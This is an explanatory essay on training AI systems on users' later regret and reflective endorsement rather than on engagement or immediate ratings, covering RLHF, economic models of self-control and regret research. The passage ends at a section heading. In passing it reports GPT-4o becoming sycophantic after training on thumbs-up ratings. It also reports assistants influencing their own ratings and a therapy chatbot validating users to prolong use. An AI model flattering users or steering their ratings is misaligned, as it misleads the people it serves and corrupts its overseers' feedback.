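# Training AI on Users' Regret and Reflective Endorsement Instead of Engagement

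## What engagement, approval, regret and endorsement each measure

AI assistants and content feeds learn what to produce partly from their users, and the companies behind them collect two kinds of signal in large amounts. One is engagement, meaning how much people use a product, with measures such as clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits. The other is immediate approval, a rating or choice that a person gives during an interaction or just after it. Companies collect both before anyone knows how things turned out. Some researchers want companies to train on later judgements instead, such as whether people regret what they did or approve of it after unhurried thought. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer at least one opt-in mode trained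 for long-term wellbeing. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) objects to the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them. Both papers are concerned with something close to a person's considered interests, meaning what she would want for herself on reflection. Nobody can observe those interests directly, so training for them depends on whether some later report tracks them well enough.

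### An angry message

Dana, an invented user, quarrels with her partner over dinner and asks an AI assistant to draft an angry message. She finds the first draft too mild and asks for a harsher one three times. She gives the fourth draft a thumbs-up, sends it and feels relief. The next morning, she reads her partner's reply and wishes she had waited. A month later, they have talked the matter through, and she is glad the subject came up but not glad about how she raised it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found about 50 real cases of people sending messages that the assistant Claude had drafted or coached, often with immediate regret.

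| Signal | When someone collects it | What it records for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | During the conversation | Four requests in twenty minutes |
| Immediate approval | On reading the draft | A thumbs-up |
| Experienced wellbeing | That evening | Relief at half past nine, unease by midnight |
| Regret | The next day | She should have waited until morning |
| Retrospective wellbeing | At the end of the week | A bad week |
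| Reflective endorsement | A month later | Glad she raised it, would not want that wording again |

A company that sees only the top two rows will conclude that the fourth draft was a success.

Regret has a fairly exact meaning in psychology. Zeelenberg (1999), in *The use of crying over spilled milk*, defined it as a "negative, cognitively based emotion" that people experience when they realise or imagine that their present situation would be better had they acted differently. Regret therefore involves a judgement as well as a feeling, and it requires a choice. Zeelenberg (2024), in *Regret*, calls it an emotion uniquely tied to decision making. If Dana's partner had moved away for a job, she might be sad without regretting anything. When Dana feels regret, she compares the morning she is having with one that never happened, in which she kept quiet, and she may imagine that other morning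 wrongly.

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of a choice, or of an influence on her, after informed and unhurried thought. It need not involve any emotion and, unlike regret, it can register that something went well. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Its example is someone who wants a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. This kind of endorsement is hard to measure because it is hypothetical, whereas a training signal has to be a judgement that somebody actually made. Dana may be uninformed and in a hurry when she answers a question on her phone.

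Experienced wellbeing is how a person feels moment by moment, reported at the time. Retrospective wellbeing is how she later judges a past period. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and Thinking about It*, call questions about current and past feelings "vastly different". To answer "How happy are you these days?" a person must retrieve, combine and evaluate memories, whereas Dana can report at half past nine that she feels relieved without doing any of this.

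Any two of these measures can give different results, as small changes to Dana's story show. If the assistant had kept producing useless drafts, she might have made twenty requests and rated every answer badly. If it had suggested waiting until morning, she might have pressed thumbs-down in irritation and been grateful the next day. She might have had a wretched evening but regretted nothing, because what she said needed saying. Anderson and colleagues mention an athlete in training, who feels discomfort and pride at the same time. A person can remember a week as terrible because of one terrible day, even if five others were pleasant. And Dana's week can be bad entirely because of her job, while she stands by the message.

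Regret and endorsement can disagree in either direction. Dana regretted the message at first, but her regret faded once the couple had talked. Suppose instead that her partner had apologised at once and she had regretted nothing, but three weeks later she discovered that her accusation was false. She would then not endorse a message she had not regretted at first. The later judgment is also not always better. If her partner had bullied her into saying sorry, her regret the next morning would be poor evidence of whether the message was a good one.

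### How a rating becomes behaviour

Developers use ratings to shape a model's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, describes the usual steps. Developers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to any answer y to a prompt x. Finally, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

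The standard formula connecting scores to choices is

P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the harsh draft scores 2 and a reply that advises waiting scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks the harsh draft is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until such predictions fit the raters' actual choices. The final step maximises the expected score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

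Developers use a reward model to save money. It stands in for people, so they need fresh human judgements less often, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The calculation is the same whatever the judgements mean and whenever people give them, so a reward model trained on next-day regret would learn to predict next-day regret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind learning from human ratings: that each rater has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling the ratings recovers the truth where raters disagree. The paper argues that the field has worked hard on the third and neglected the other two. Developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications, but Sharma and colleagues still describe human feedback as central.

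In practice, developers combine several reward signals and give each a weight. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix that went wrong. In April 2025 the company updated its GPT-4o model, and one of the changes was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them without justification. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting this tendency. Users' immediate approval also influenced the decision to launch. The company had tested the model on a small number of users, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it and began to withdraw it within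 days.

Developers have stayed with early signals for practical reasons. Anderson and colleagues write that labels from a single session are cheap to collect and easy to optimise, while feedback on long-run outcomes is sparse and noisy. Dana's evening produced four requests and a rating at no extra cost, but no record of her regret unless somebody asked her about it. Usage-based pricing and retention targets give developers another reason to use early signals, because they reward continued use even where less of it would serve the person better. Models also change quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a verdict collected after a month may well concern a version no longer in service.

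Measuring over a longer period does not solve the problem by itself. Denton and colleagues note that the builders of recommender systems, the software that selects items for a feed, moved from clicks and likes towards "long-term value", but then mostly measured that value as retention or sustained engagement. If Dana opens a feed every day for a year, the company can record all her visits without learning whether she is glad of them.

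### The other meaning of regret

In machine learning, "regret" is also a technical term for how much less a decision-maker achieved than the best available action would have achieved, whether or not anyone feels regret. The two meanings are easy to confuse because some papers on learning from human preferences use the technical one.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, apply it to the way people compare two stretches of behaviour. Most work assumes that people prefer the stretch that collected more reward. Knox and colleagues think it more realistic that people prefer the one that strayed less from optimal decisions. For an action a in a situation s, the regret is

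regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Here V*(s) is the expected total reward from s onwards if every decision is the best possible, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total if action a is taken first and every later decision is the best possible. The regret of a longer stretch is the sum of the regrets of its steps. For example, two walkers are heading for a goal, and each step loses them one point. They leave the same square and take two steps, one straight towards the goal and the other straight away from it. Each has lost two points, so on the usual assumption an observer should have no preference between them. But the second walker is now four steps further from the goal than the first, so the second has a regret of 4 and the first has a regret of 0.

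Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, use a related quantity to train language models. Drawing on psychology, they argue that people judge an action against what could have been done instead, so their concept of regret sounds much like Zeelenberg's. However, they tested the method on mathematical reasoning and datasets of human preferences, not on what users thought the next day. They note in a footnote that their usage differs slightly from the standard one in online learning, where regret accumulates over many episodes.

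The regret Dana feels can differ completely from regret in the technical sense. If sending the message was the best choice given the odds but it went badly by chance, her technical regret is zero, because both terms in the formula are expected values. She may still regret sending it. If a much better option existed and she never learned of it, her technical regret is large even though she feels none. When Anderson and colleagues name reduced regret as something to train for, they mean the feeling.

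### Five tests for a training signal

A usable training signal has to reflect users' considered interests, stay consistent when they are asked again, and be traceable to a particular response. It also has to be hard for the system it trains to influence, and cheap to collect without intruding on privacy. Engagement is easy to trace to a response and cheap to collect, which largely explains its popularity.

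We can only judge indirectly whether a signal tracks a person's considered interests. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference persists over time, survives a rewording of the question, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what she does. For Dana, the most telling test is probably the last one, whether she asks for another harsh draft or puts the phone away the next time she is furious. People also have to be answering the same question. When one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, their scores measure three different things. "Do you regret it?" has the same weakness, because Dana could be thinking of the quarrel, of having sent anything at all, or of one sentence in the fourth draft.

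Stability is easier to check, and ordinary ratings often do poorly on it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, with their earlier choices hidden. Their "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers kept only the "much better" ones for testing models. Ten people is a very small sample, but Ghafouri and colleagues found in existing rating data that inconsistency can change the conclusions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A stable signal may still be invalid, since a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent. Some changes of mind also come from learning rather than noise, as Dana's partly did over the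 month, so a fair test would ask her twice with the same information.

A late signal is hard to attribute to any one response. Denton and colleagues point out that people use an AI system amid many other personal and social influences, so it is difficult to tell whether the model caused a change in their lives. Dana's regret might come from the fourth draft, from the assistant's failure to suggest waiting, or from the quarrel itself. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to address it, each requiring more effort than the last. Developers could score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to take the other person's perspective. They could train a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how it will turn out. Or they could compare whole conversations by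 their results, which avoids assigning credit to individual replies but means gathering outcomes over weeks. The first method takes the least effort but requires the most trust, because someone must still show that the features lead to the outcomes.

Training tends to reinforce whatever raises a system's score, including changes in the person who gives the score. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes immediate ratings unreliable. A user who rates advice on the spot is rating her prediction of how it will turn out, and the advice can influence that prediction. If the assistant tells Dana that her partner will respect her for speaking plainly, she is more likely to give a thumbs-up, even though the morning will go no better. Liang and colleagues instead train on ratings given after the rater has seen a simulated outcome. Delaying the rating protects less against the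 assistant's influence if Dana returns to the same assistant the next day and it tells her she was right.

A next-day question about regret is useful only if someone can link the answer to the conversation. That requires keeping a record that Dana sent her partner an angry message, and then bringing it up with her. She may not reply, and people who reply may differ from those who don't. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups can be biased, sparse and intrusive, and recommend that they be opt-in and collect as little as possible. They would use the answers first to evaluate models, and to train them only once researchers have validated the measure. Diaries and panel studies that follow the same people over time yield richer answers, but Denton and colleagues note that these methods are hard to scale, and the results usually arrive after developers have finished building the model.

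## Economic models of self-control

Answers to questions about regret arrive late and cost money to collect. Companies could do without them if they could infer what users want from behaviour they already record. Economists' standard method for this is revealed preference, in which they infer that a person prefers the option she picks to the others she could have had. A company makes the same inference when it treats watch time as a sign of value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the method's weakness with a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. Her host may conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl. That would be right if the bowl had held salad, but she is hoping he will put the chips somewhere else.

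Behavioural economists have built several models of people who act against their own judgement. They disagree about why people do this and what counts as welfare when it happens.

### Three models of giving in

Present-biased discounting, a model that economists associate with David Laibson, applies an extra discount to everything that is not happening now. A person values a plan as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

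Here u₀ is what she gets now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are what she gets in later periods. The factor δ represents ordinary patience and reduces a payoff's value slightly for each period of delay. The factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of all later payoffs by the same proportion.

Suppose that Dana, the invented user who sent the angry message, is in bed with her phone. Watching clips until one in the morning would give her a pleasure of 5 tonight and tiredness with a disutility of 7 tomorrow. With β = 0.6 and δ = 1, the tiredness counts for only 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 tonight, so watching is worth 5 − 4.2 = 0.8 and she does it. If she had decided the day before, both the pleasure and the tiredness would have been in the future, so watching would have been worth 0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2 and she would have decided against it. The two decisions differ even though she learned nothing new in between.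 If β were 1, they would agree, whatever the value of δ.

Economists who use this model usually calculate welfare with β set to 1, which makes Dana's late night worth 5 − 7 = −2. Asking her the next morning whether she regrets it might not recover that figure, because by then the pleasure is over and she is dealing with the tiredness. If she gives past pleasure little weight, she will also regret a night with 10 units of pleasure and 7 of tiredness, although she would have approved of it in advance.

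Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modeled a person as a planner, who cares about her whole life, and a series of doers, who each care only about their own moment. The doer makes each choice, but the planner can influence it by making the doer feel guilty, which spoils some of the pleasure, or by restricting the options beforehand, for example by leaving the phone in another room. Welfare in this model is the planner's valuation. It includes every doer's pleasure, so tonight's pleasure still counts, but the planner alone decides how much tomorrow matters.

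Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer did without a second self. Their model describes one person with consistent preferences over menus, meaning the sets of options she will face later, and it includes a cost of resisting temptation. If u is how good an option is for her and v is how tempting it is, a menu is worth

(highest u + v on the menu) − (highest v on the menu)

Suppose going to bed has u = 5 and v = 0, while the feed has u = 2 and v = 2. Dana goes to bed because its u + v is 5, compared with 4 for the feed. But resisting the feed lowers the evening's value by 2, to 3. Without the phone, it would have been worth 5. The company records no use that evening, yet she would have been better off without the app. If the feed's temptation (v) were 4, she would give in, and the evening would be worth 2. Welfare here is the value of the whole menu, after subtracting the effort of resisting.

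All three models can explain why someone would want a commitment device, a restriction that she places on her own later choices, such as a daily time limit. Paying for such a device is evidence of a self-control problem, because a person without that problem has little reason to do so. But people who don't want a device may still have the problem. For example, someone with a β of 0.6 who believes that it is 1 will see no need for a limit, even if she needs one.

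### A feed that keeps people too long

Engagement can rise while a user's welfare falls. Suppose the first ten clips of an evening are each worth 1 unit of utility to Dana, and every later clip is worth −0.5 because she would rather be asleep. If she stops after ten, her utility is 10. If the feed keeps her watching for 40 clips, engagement quadruples, but her utility falls to 10 − (30 × 0.5) = −5.

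Kleinberg and colleagues model how this could happen even on a platform that wants only to make its users happy. They divide the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and they treat the preferences of system 2 as the person's actual ones. If a clip appeals to system 1, she goes on to the next clip automatically. Only when it does not appeal to system 1 does system 2 get to decide whether to leave. Four quantities determine the result:

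- **Value (v̄)** is the average worth of a clip while she is still interested.
- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each clip, that she is still interested.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that a clip appeals to system 1, so that she continues whether or not she wants to.
- **The outside option (W)** is what she could have gained by spending the time elsewhere.

On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) clips. Once it has had enough, system 1 keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) clips, and each of those costs her W. If she opens the app, the expected results are therefore

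clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Dana's evening fits these formulas with q = 0.9, v̄ = 1.5 and W = 0.5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its clips more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Clips watched | Dana's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 5.5 |
| 0.952 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.968 | 0 (40 if she opened the app) | 0 (−5 if she opened the app) |

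In the last row, system 2 foresees a bad evening, so Dana does not open the app. A company that tracked only the length of her sessions would see steady improvement until she quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes engagement gives the user a utility of exactly zero. Dana could end up at −5 only if she misjudged how long she would stay or arrived without deciding to, perhaps through a clip embedded in a friend's message.

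Longer sessions can also be good for the user. If the platform finds better clips that interest her for longer, both her sessions and her utility grow, and one cannot tell this apart from rising moreishness by session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. An assistant that spreads a simple answer over five replies would have this second fault, even if it were no more moreish.

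The model also gives a reason not to train a feed simply to minimise regret. Suppose that more moreish clips are also somewhat better, so that v̄ = 1.5 + 0.2p. Dana's utility then peaks at 10.5 when p = 0.5, even though she watches one clip more than she wanted. A company that eliminated unwanted clips by setting p to 0 would leave her with a utility of 10. It could also eliminate them by driving her away. Kleinberg and colleagues would therefore treat regretful use mainly as evidence of what kind of content a platform has, and so of how far to trust its engagement data. They suggest other checks too. If satisfaction in surveys rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they were probably staying on impulse.

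### Recovering considered preferences from behaviour

Some researchers have tried to infer people's considered preferences from behavioural data. *System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024), proposes looking at whether people come back instead of what they click or how long they watch. The researchers assume that a merely gratifying session makes another visit more likely for a short time, while a useful one has a lasting effect. Celebrity gossip might bring someone back within the hour, while a good video about mending a tap might bring them back the next time something in the house breaks. If the two effects fade at different speeds, researchers can separate them with a statistical model and train the feed on the lasting one. Agarwal and colleagues showed that this works on synthetic data, which they generated to fit their assumption.

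Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine choices with ratings. They give every item an enrichment u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation v, which is its immediate pull. Both affect what she chooses and how she rates it, but in different proportions:

choice score = λ_C u + (1 − λ_C) v

rating score = λ_F u + (1 − λ_F) v

The central assumption is that λ_F is larger than λ_C, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. Suppose λ_C is 0.25 and λ_F is 0.75. A demanding documentary with u = 8 and v = 2 gets a rating score of 6.5 and a choice score of 3.5. A lively science show with u = 5 and v = 6 gets a rating score of 5.25 and a choice score of 5.75. Dana therefore rates the documentary higher but watches the show. The platform can use this mismatch to estimate how much of each item's appeal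 is temptation.

Recommending the most enriching item can still be a mistake. One member of the team once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The best recommendation also depends on what the user would do otherwise. If Dana's alternative tonight is online gambling, with u = 0 and v = 6, its choice score of 4.5 is higher than the documentary's but lower than the science show's, so the show is the better recommendation. If her alternative is revising for an exam, with u = 9 and v = 1, even the documentary would draw her away from something better, so the platform should offer something dull or nothing at all.

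Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users and on MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. The method beat recommenders based on ratings or clicks alone. When the simulated alternatives off the platform were poor, even recommenders based on clicks did better than those based on ratings, because they kept users away from those alternatives. MovieLens does not record which films people were offered and turned down, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation did not affect its ratings. Thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, which is a reason to doubt that assumption for chatbots.

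Users can also try to correct an algorithm themselves by ignoring what they do not want it to show them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the trouble. In his model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm maximises engagement. Suppose a tempting clip is worth 8 to Dana and a calmer one is worth 10, but the tempting clip holds her for longer. If she always accepts the tempting clip, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses it once and the algorithm learns from this, she gets nothing now and 10 every time afterwards. Refusing pays only if she values the next step at more than 80% of the present one, which amounts to looking more than five interactions ahead. In general, her horizon has to exceed

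r_calm / (r_calm − r_tempting)

where r is what each clip is worth to her. If the tempting clip were worth 9, she would have to look more than ten interactions ahead. These thresholds apply when other users' tastes push the algorithm so strongly towards tempting clips that occasional refusals make no difference.

Below the threshold, Dana accepts every tempting clip, so her record matches that of someone who prefers them. Two people with the same interests can therefore leave opposite records because one is more patient. A signal that takes a little effort, such as pressing a button to show disinterest, would help. If tempting clips hold her twice as long as calm ones and pressing the button lowers her utility by 1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5, because she can signal her preference and still watch some tempting clips. Shirali applies the same reasoning to a therapy chatbot that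 keeps conversations going by offering validation, even if this delays the user's progress. The analysis is entirely mathematical and assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them.

### A field test with 2,000 phone users

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested a model of this kind on real behaviour. In spring 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant initially spent 153 minutes a day. When asked about their phones in general, 42% said they used them the right amount, and almost everyone else said too much.

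The researchers randomly assigned two treatments independently of each other. One was a bonus of $2.50 for every hour people cut from their use over three weeks. The other was a feature that let people set a daily time limit on each app, with any change taking effect the next day. Setting limits was optional and unpaid.

About 89% of participants who had the limit-setting feature set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. They also valued the feature, giving up $4.20 on average to keep it for three weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. Participants without either treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even after a reminder of how much they had been using. This suggests that people are mostly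 but not fully aware of their self-control problems.

The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. In the three weeks after the payments ended, people who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than those who had not, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that use is habit-forming, since using an app less now makes people want it less later. This complicates the proposal to train on return visits, because a lasting increase in visits may come from habit rather than usefulness.

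To estimate how much use is due to self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues assume that temptation adds a fixed amount to the apparent value of each hour at the moment of choice. The bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, and the limits cut it by 24 minutes a day in their first three weeks. At the same rate, a bonus of about $1.09 an hour would match the effect of the limits, and this is the estimated strength of temptation. Habit adds to the effect over time, because an extra minute of use a day for three weeks leads to about 0.34 of a minute a day in the following three weeks and 0.10 in the three after that. Over the long run, this roughly doubles the 24 minutes to 48, which is 31% of use.

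The 31% figure depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that a limit removes all temptation and has no other effect. Most of their alternative assumptions give a higher figure. But the surveys guided participants through choosing limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had less effect. The figure therefore partly reflects what people say they want when someone helps them act on it. The model also predicts that the effect of limits will grow as habits weaken, but it shrank slightly during the study.

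Participants also vary widely around this average. By the model's estimate, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A feed trained to reduce everyone's use by a third would therefore be wrong for many people.

People can also use an app more than they would like without being harmed by it overall. The bonus raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and the effect of the limits was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated loss from temptation was $4.62 per person over three weeks. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) compare the national total of about $20 billion a year with estimates that a single platform gives American users benefits worth $50 billion to over $300 billion. They add that the experiment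 took place before short videos became so popular, so the size of the problem may have changed.

The brief also proposes a way to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it when it is there. If it makes them want to allow themselves more time in future, it is simply enjoyable. A company could apply this test by asking users which features they want tomorrow and then carrying out their choice, so that the answer has consequences. The company would learn little from people who do not realise they have a problem, and a choice about a whole feature would not show which clip or reply caused the problem.

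### Whether there is an inner self to recover

All these methods require someone to decide which choices express what a person really wants. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the point of view of system 2, and Allcott and colleagues define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to this approach in a 2016 paper, *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and tries to correct for the faults to recover what the inner agent prefers. In their view, psychology provides no evidence that such an agent exists, or that its preferences would be consistent if it did.

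A cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information and flawless reasoning, she could still feel more like eating cake when it is in front of her, so correcting her errors would not reveal one true ranking of cake and fruit. Similarly, Dana may want ten clips when she thinks about it at breakfast and forty when she is lying in bed, and there may be no fact about which number she really prefers.

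The data from *Digital Addiction* can support either side. The limits participants set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but actual use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because most participants could postpone a limit when they reached it. Someone who believes in a considered preference will attribute the gap to temptation. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden could reply that people wanted one thing when they set the limit and another when it took effect. Some participants may also have had a good reason to continue.

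In reply to the paper, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that economists can correct preferences for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. If Dana thinks a clip lasts two minutes and it lasts twenty, economists can ask what she would have chosen had she known its length. This reply works best for mistakes about facts, and helps less when she knows exactly how long the clip is and how tired she will be.

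Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a measure of welfare that does not depend on hidden preferences. Roughly, they call one option better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available, in any situation that counts. If Dana chooses ten clips over forty at breakfast and forty over ten at night, this rule doesn't rank the two options unless there are grounds for excluding one of her choices, such as evidence that she was misinformed. The rule is cautious, but it doesn't settle most cases in which people struggle with themselves.

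A more practical reply is that the wish to use an app less can be stable even if it does not come from a deeper self. Most participants in the experiment kept their limits for weeks after the last survey had reminded them. Those who had expressed the strongest wish to cut down also reported benefiting most from the treatments. To separate temptation from a real change of mind, Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different rules for extending a limit. Some could extend it immediately, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and some could not extend it. Someone who no longer wants more time after two minutes probably had a brief urge, while someone who waits twenty minutes and still carries on may have a good reason.

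The objection is most damaging to methods that infer a hidden preference ranking from clicks. A company that asks Dana what she endorses and trains on her answer does not have to assume that she already had the answer before it asked. But it still has to choose when to ask her, and that choice determines which of her selves over time it treats as authoritative.

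## Laboratory studies of regret and memory

A company that asks Dana what she thinks of a late night on her phone might get different answers at midnight, at breakfast and a year later. A later answer should be better if she has learned more by then, but it can also be worse, because people remember selectively and find reasons for what they have already done. Psychologists can study these effects in the laboratory, where they control what happens to people and can compare it with what people report afterwards.

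### Regretting actions and inactions

People seem to regret their actions most soon after the event, and their inactions relatively more as time passes. Gilovich and Medvec (1994) proposed this pattern in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* to reconcile the finding that a misfortune hurts more when it results from acting than from doing nothing with the finding that people looking back on their lives mostly regret things they never did. In one study, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, whether their most regretted action or inaction troubled them more. For the past week, 17 chose the action and 15 the inaction. For their whole lives, 5 chose the action and 27 the inaction.

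Later results are weaker. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, ran the study as an exhibit at a Chicago museum, where 2,600 visitors wrote down one regretted action and one regretted inaction and hung a card on a peg to show which was worse. Visitors who thought about the last few days chose the action 58% of the time, and those who thought about their whole lives chose it 51%. The difference was 7 percentage points, compared with 37 in Ithaca. Richardson and Gilovich suspect that many of the visitors were too young to have long-standing regrets. Another team had already repeated four of the original designs and found the pattern in all but the bus-stop study.

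Researchers have also disagreed about what the pattern means. Gilovich and Medvec thought that regretted actions fade because people do something about them, such as apologising, or come to terms with them. They thought regretted inactions last because the fears that held people back later seem weak, and because people imagine an ever better version of the life they missed. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman replied that these long-term regrets are mostly wistful and do not trouble people much. The two sides then ran three studies together, reported in *Varieties of regret*. They found that regretted actions brought mainly "hot" emotions such as anger, while regretted inactions brought both wistfulness and despair, so each side was partly right.

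An assistant trained on next-day regret could therefore become too cautious. Suppose a user wonders whether to ask for a raise, and the chance of success is 60%. Success is worth 10 to her, a refusal is worth −5 because it is embarrassing, and saying nothing is worth 0. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 on average. The next day, however, she would rate a success +2, a refusal −4 because it still stings, and silence 0 because she never finds out what asking would have brought. Asking would average 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so the assistant would learn to advise silence. If the company waited twenty years, she might rate a refusal only −1 and silence −2, and the assistant would learn to push people into asking even when the odds were poor. These numbers are invented, and the studies asked about people's biggest regrets, so nobody knows how strong the effect is for the small decisions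 people usually bring to a chatbot.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

"Do you regret it?" can be a question about a decision or about its result. Terry Connolly and Marcel Zeelenberg proposed in 2002 that regret has two components, comparing the outcome with something better and blaming oneself for choosing badly. Dana might send a friend a kind, careful message that happens to arrive during a funeral. She would wish it had gone differently but not think she had decided badly. If she drove home half asleep and arrived safely, she might blame herself even though nothing went wrong. A company training an assistant mostly needs to know about the decision, since the assistant can't control luck.

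People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome, even when they try. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students to judge a series of medical decisions that differed only in who made them and how they turned out. The students rated the decisions higher when they had succeeded. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test online with 692 people, using one of the cases. In it, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Each participant read that either the patient or his physician had chosen the operation, and that it had either succeeded or failed. They then rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

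| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |

These effects are large, at 0.77 and 1.10 standard deviations. Among the 44 people who said the outcome should not count, the average rating was still 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Bad luck lowered the physician's ratings more than the patient's, which is a bad sign for AI systems that give advice. But a single scenario about a stranger is a narrow basis for predicting how users will judge an assistant.

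Judging by results is reasonable when nobody knows the odds. Suppose Dana thinks an assistant's tax advice is equally likely to come from a good system, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 50% of the time. If the advice fails, the chance that the system is good drops from 50% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the advice works, the chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. She is therefore right to rate the assistant lower after a failure. In the bypass case, participants already knew the 8% risk, so they could learn little from one death about whether operating had been a good decision.

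Ratings given after the outcome can also make an assistant reckless, because they show how often things went wrong but hardly show how badly. If people give +2 to anything that turned out well and −2 to anything that turned out badly, an investment tip that brings a small gain to 95% of users and bankrupts the other 5% will average 1.8. A savings plan that pleases 85% and mildly disappoints 15% will average 1.4.

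### How people remember an episode

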